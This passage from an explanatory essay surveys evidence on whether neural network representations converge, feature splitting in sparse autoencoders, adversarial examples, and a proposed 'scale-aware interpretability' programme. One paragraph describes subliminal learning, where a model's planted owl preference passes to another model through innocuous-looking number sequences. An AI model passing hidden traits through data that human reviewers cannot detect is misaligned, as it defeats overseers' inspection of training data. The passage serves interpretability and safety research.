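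That correlation is partly to be expected. When no two distances are equal, the shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the network. The new score is therefore also largely local, which weakens the conclusion that global structure converges.

The study then reduces the credit for a shared link when the two models disagree about its length. A parameter τ sets how strict this is. A 10 per cent disagreement reduces the credit to 0.91 when τ = 1, to 0.39 when τ = 0.1, and almost to zero when τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the local scores fell to 86, 39 and 6 per cent of their original values, and their rise with capability weakened. Typical length differences of 15 to 20 per cent would produce roughly these percentages. Models thus seem to agree approximately on the distances between shared neighbours. This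 agreement may mean little, because near neighbours often lie at similar distances in representations with many units.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the link between performance and similarity in the 2024 work is limited to the neighbour score. So "representations converge" is best read as a claim about neighbours unless a study shows more.

### Agreement on coarse and fine structure

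Koepke and colleagues separated coarse from fine agreement by changing how many items the models can choose neighbours from. Among 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because nothing closer is available. They kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and searched for neighbours among up to 15 million others.

| Items to choose from | Score for the ten nearest | Score for the single nearest |
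|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

As the collection grew, scores stayed stable for pairs of models that both handled pictures or both handled text. They also stayed stable for picture–text pairs if k was kept at 1 per cent of the collection.

Models that agree only on coarse categories would produce this pattern. Suppose two models sort items into the same 100 equal categories but arrange the items within each category independently. In a collection of 1,000, each category has ten items, so the two models' lists of ten nearest neighbours are almost identical. In a collection of a million, each category has 10,000 items, and the lists of ten share only 0.1 per cent of their items on average. Lists of 10,000 would again match almost perfectly.

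On this reading, the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found was already coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 per cent. Koepke and colleagues make the same point with the example of a photograph of a car. The vision model finds cars in the same pose and the language model finds captions about the same make of car, so their choices don't match even though both are reasonable.

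Their figures also suggest some agreement at a finer level than broad categories. In the collection of 15 million items, two models would score 0.008 if each drew ten items at random from the same pool of 1,250, or one item in 12,000. The corresponding pool in the small collection is 74 items, or one in 14. But these scores are averages, and perhaps a few distinctive pictures have nearly perfect matches while the rest have none. Koepke and colleagues reply to a similar point that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score far above chance is still not convergence.

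They also found that more detailed captions do not produce fine agreement, and that similarity rises with language ability but levels off for recent models. The levelling off matters because the 204 pairings use language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which date from 2022 and 2023.

Disagreement over fine detail between a picture model and a text model does not count heavily against the retention argument, because the two learn from different observations. A caption rarely records the pose of a car, for example. The argument predicts shared variables only where models observe the same things. Two other lines of work come closer to that condition. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares networks that predict how the same environment changes, and reports evidence that they converge, with limits that depend on the architecture. *From Plato to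 Aristotle* (2026) describes research on artificial languages that share the upper levels of a grammar. Researchers can use the best possible predictor for these languages to derive when two models should have the same neighbours and when they should have the same coordinates, and trained networks matched these predictions.

A more direct test of retention would check whether a larger model also distinguishes the groups that a small one does when both are trained on the same kind of data. Comparing vision models with language models does not test this, and neither would finding that two models behave alike. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations did not align. Similarly, networks with the same learning curve can rely on different patterns.

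### Does a larger dictionary refine the same features?

Researchers can also look for levels of detail inside a single model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the numbers in one of the model's layers as a combination of entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it to reproduce those numbers with as few entries as possible, hoping that each entry, or feature, will correspond to one concept.

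Larger dictionaries tend to contain more specific features. In Greenspan and colleagues' example, a "scientist" feature splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. They compare this to renormalization, where quantities that look the same at a coarse resolution separate at a finer one. If the comparison is right, the coarse feature should be recoverable from the fine ones, as a block spin is from the spins in its block.

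The requirement to use few entries can produce splitting for another reason. Suppose a model represents Einstein by adding a "scientist" direction and an "Einstein" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. A dictionary with one entry for each direction needs a total activation of 2 to represent him. A single entry that points along their sum reproduces the same numbers with an activation of 1.41. If training penalizes total activation, it favours the combined entry, and the "scientist" entry then responds to every scientist except Einstein. The model's own "scientist" direction has not changed, but the dictionary's "scientist" entry is no longer a reliable sign that the direction is present.

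In *A is for Absorption* (2025), David Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in real language models and named them feature absorption. They tested with first letters because every word's first letter is known. A feature that seemed to detect words beginning with a certain letter missed some of them, because more specific features responded to those words instead.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only divide up what smaller ones contain. They moved features from a large dictionary into a small one. Some could replace existing features with a similar function. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so they carried information that the small dictionary had missed. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, and it split an "Einstein" feature into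 "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This fits poorly with a tree in which Einstein belongs under "scientist" alone.

The results also vary between training runs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that about 30 per cent of the features were shared. Physicists accept that different renormalization schemes have different coarse variables, so this mismatch does not rule out a common underlying structure. But one should not treat an individual split as a fact about the model until other runs reproduce it.

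Greenspan and colleagues find more encouragement in two newer designs. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries of increasing size, and the smallest ones learn coarse features. Matching-pursuit autoencoders repeatedly choose the feature that best explains what remains, and the early choices tend to be coarse. Greenspan and colleagues think this agreement strengthens the case that the coarse-to-fine order is intrinsic to the model. But both methods favour features that account for a lot of the data, and a general feature such as "scientist" is active far more often than "Einstein". They might therefore find the same order in any data where general features are common.

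Feature splitting is probably partly real refinement and partly an effect of the dictionary used to extract the features. Either way, it provides little direct evidence about learners with more data, because a larger dictionary gives a finer view of the same model.

### Small changes that alter the answer

Fine details can have a large effect on a network's answer. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a picture too slightly for people to notice could make an image classifier assign it to the wrong class. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples.

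Small changes can add up even in a simple classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights drawn at random from a bell curve. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. When each value is raised or lowered at random by the same small amount, the effects on the output mostly cancel. If each change instead has the sign of its weight, all the changes push the output the same way, and their combined effect is about 310 times the typical random one. Most small changes to the picture are therefore nearly harmless, so testing with random noise would give little warning of the dangerous one.

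Richard Kenway's *Vulnerability of Deep Learning* (2018) proposes an account based on renormalization, in which each of a network's possible classifications corresponds to a fixed point. If a fixed point has a relevant direction, a small change to the input along that direction grows through the layers and can alter the result. Kenway also proposes a numerical method, adapted from simulations in physics, for finding these directions in a trained network, which could reveal weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

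The idea that disturbances grow through the layers is useful. If each layer multiplies a disturbance by 1.5, 20 layers multiply it by more than 3,000. But a network has no single repeated step whose fixed points and exponents one could calculate, and one can measure the growth directly without them. The theory also needs to explain why small changes can make a classifier mislabel so many ordinary pictures. Small effects adding up over many pixels explain part of this, even in a classifier with one layer, which has no flow from layer to layer.

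The details that change a network's answer can be meaningful, as Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They slightly altered small photographs so that a trained network assigned them to randomly chosen classes, then labelled the photographs with those classes. A person would typically see something like a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these examples still classified about 63 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten classes. The alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of each class.

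A network that uses such patterns relies on fine details that people overlook but that help predict the label. For this observable, fine detail is more than a small correction, so the first premise of the retention argument fails. More data would not necessarily make the network stop using these details, because they are predictive.

Seemingly random detail can affect what a language model learns. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent before training, although the data contained no references to animals. Summarizing the data as "random-looking numbers" would have discarded the detail that caused this change. The effect, which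 they called subliminal learning, generally failed when the two models had different starting weights, so the same detail could be relevant to one learner and irrelevant to another.

### Scale-aware interpretability

In a February 2026 paper, Greenspan and colleagues propose a research programme on this problem, which they call scale-aware interpretability. Interpretability means working out what happens inside a network. They argue that current tools are designed to reconstruct a network's activity accurately or describe it in terms people understand, but offer no guarantee about what the description leaves out.

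They distinguish implicit from explicit renormalization. Implicit renormalization is the coarse-graining that a network does during training or while it processes an input. A language model may, for instance, track the topic and speaker over a long passage but handle grammar over a few words. Explicit renormalization is the coarse-graining that a researcher does afterwards with a tool, for example by grouping neurons or keeping only the strongest patterns. The network has its own cutoff, and the tool adds another, such as the size of a dictionary or a threshold on variance. A good tool should not be designed to resolve detail that the network never learned, though a researcher may choose a coarser description.

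A coarse-graining procedure in this programme takes a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, one or more observables, and an error budget for each observable. It should return a smaller set of features, a ranking of their relevance, and a bound on the influence of everything it leaves out. An observable might be task performance or a measure of unsafe behaviour, and a feature that is irrelevant to one observable may be essential to another.

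A made-up example with three directions in a network's activity shows why the observable matters. Each direction's effect on the observable is the usual variation along that direction multiplied by how strongly the observable responds to it.

| Direction | Usual variation | Effect on a score for the topic of the reply | Effect on a score for leaking a password |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
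| B | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

With an error budget of 0.05, a researcher studying the topic can keep A and discard the others. One studying the password must keep B and C but can discard A, even though A varies most. If the error budget for the password score is 0.2, C alone is enough. Principal component analysis would keep A in every case because it does not use the observable.

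### The guarantee and what would be needed to prove it

The guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues seek is that changes confined to the discarded directions cannot move the observable by more than a stated amount, ε. If c stands for the kept variables, d and d′ for two settings of the discarded ones, and X for the observable, one can write it as

|X(c, d) − X(c, d′)| ≤ ε

for every d and d′ in some allowed range. The range matters. Direction C normally varies by 0.01, but an unusual input might move it ten times as far and use up the whole budget for the topic score.

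An average is also much easier to control than the worst case. Suppose a description discards 1,000 directions, each of which can change the observable by up to 0.001. If the changes have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.03. If an adversarial example is chosen so that they all have the same sign, they can add up to 1.

Greenspan and colleagues recognize this difference. They think a probabilistic bound, under which the discarded components probably have little influence, is reasonably achievable, but they would prefer a strict bound that covers rare and potentially catastrophic cases. They suggest disturbing the discarded directions and measuring how much the observable changes. This can disprove a proposed bound, but establishing a strict one requires either a proof or a search that is certain to find the worst disturbance.

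The guarantee is also limited to changes confined to the discarded directions, and altering the input will usually change the kept variables too. Because layers are nonlinear, a change in one layer's discarded directions can reach the next layer's kept directions. A bound on a whole network would therefore have to track the change through every layer.

To prevent this kind of leakage, Greenspan and colleagues look for a property they call hierarchical conditional independence, which means that once the coarse variables are known, the fine variables in a local region have almost no further connection to the chosen observable. They give block spins as the clearest physical example, though even there the independence is usually approximate, as it was for the majority rule in the Ising row.

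They also describe how discarding small components could spoil the observable. The researcher may have chosen the wrong scale, put the cutoff in the wrong place or misjudged how much detail the computation needs. A feature could also be dangerously irrelevant, like the coupling in a magnet that shrinks towards zero but still determines the magnetization. A researcher who ranked features by size would then discard an essential one.

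Greenspan and colleagues propose two products but leave both for future work. The first is a toy model of renormalization, a small network trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy, where they could check whether a procedure finds the right levels. The second is a general tool for real models, which they hope will eventually outperform sparse autoencoders. They modeled this plan on the history of sparse autoencoders, which began with a toy model of how a network can store more features than it has neurons.

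They concede that finding a network's natural scales is largely an empirical matter, and that there may be no fixed points or universality to find. They also concede that the tools may require too much compute to run on the largest models, and that guarantees proved in idealized cases may weaken in practice. At first, they expect rigorous separation of scales only in toy models and under restricted conditions.

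### Objections and later work

A field theorist pointed out that an earlier forum post on the approach, *Renormalization Redux*, did not name a regulator, which physicists use to cut off the part of a calculation they do not trust. In physics a regulator needs a justification, such as that the theory holds only at low energies. People who replied proposed the ratio of depth to width as one possible cutoff and a scale in the data as another, but acknowledged that nobody knew how the two fit together. The 2026 paper discusses cutoffs at greater length, but still treats the natural scale as something to be discovered.

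Another commenter argued that one cannot decide what matters by looking only inside the network. Many details that affect the network's next-token prediction, the obvious choice of observable, are unimportant. A model might digress and return to the subject without any lasting effect. People want to know the model's effect in the real world, which is hard to measure. Once they have identified a harmful behaviour well enough to measure it, they may not need an elaborate tool to understand it.

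The 2026 paper answers part of this objection by making the observable an explicit input, which means that relevance depends on a choice made outside the network. The harder part remains, because a bound on one measure of unsafe behaviour would not cover harms that nobody had thought to measure.

A third commenter asked whether the approach assumes that all parts of a network are much alike. They imagined trying to understand a tiger's behaviour by averaging over a complete chemical record of it, which might capture its temperature but miss its organs. The reply compared a network to a metal with impurities. Physicists can describe the nearest few impurities individually and treat distant ones as background noise. Similarly, one might explain a particular behaviour by a few specific circuits and treat the rest of the network as background with known statistics. This plan is sensible, but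 it requires a way to tell which circuits are nearby, and a network has no agreed measure of distance.

Greenspan and colleagues list several developments since they began the work, including a method for finding features from how a network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and software that generates artificial data with a known hierarchy. They also cite the studies of learning curves and of tokenization described earlier. These provide test cases and candidate scales, but none of them puts a bound on how much discarding detail affects a chosen behaviour. The October 2026 study of grokking doesn't either, because it does not test whether merging neurons preserves the network's answers.
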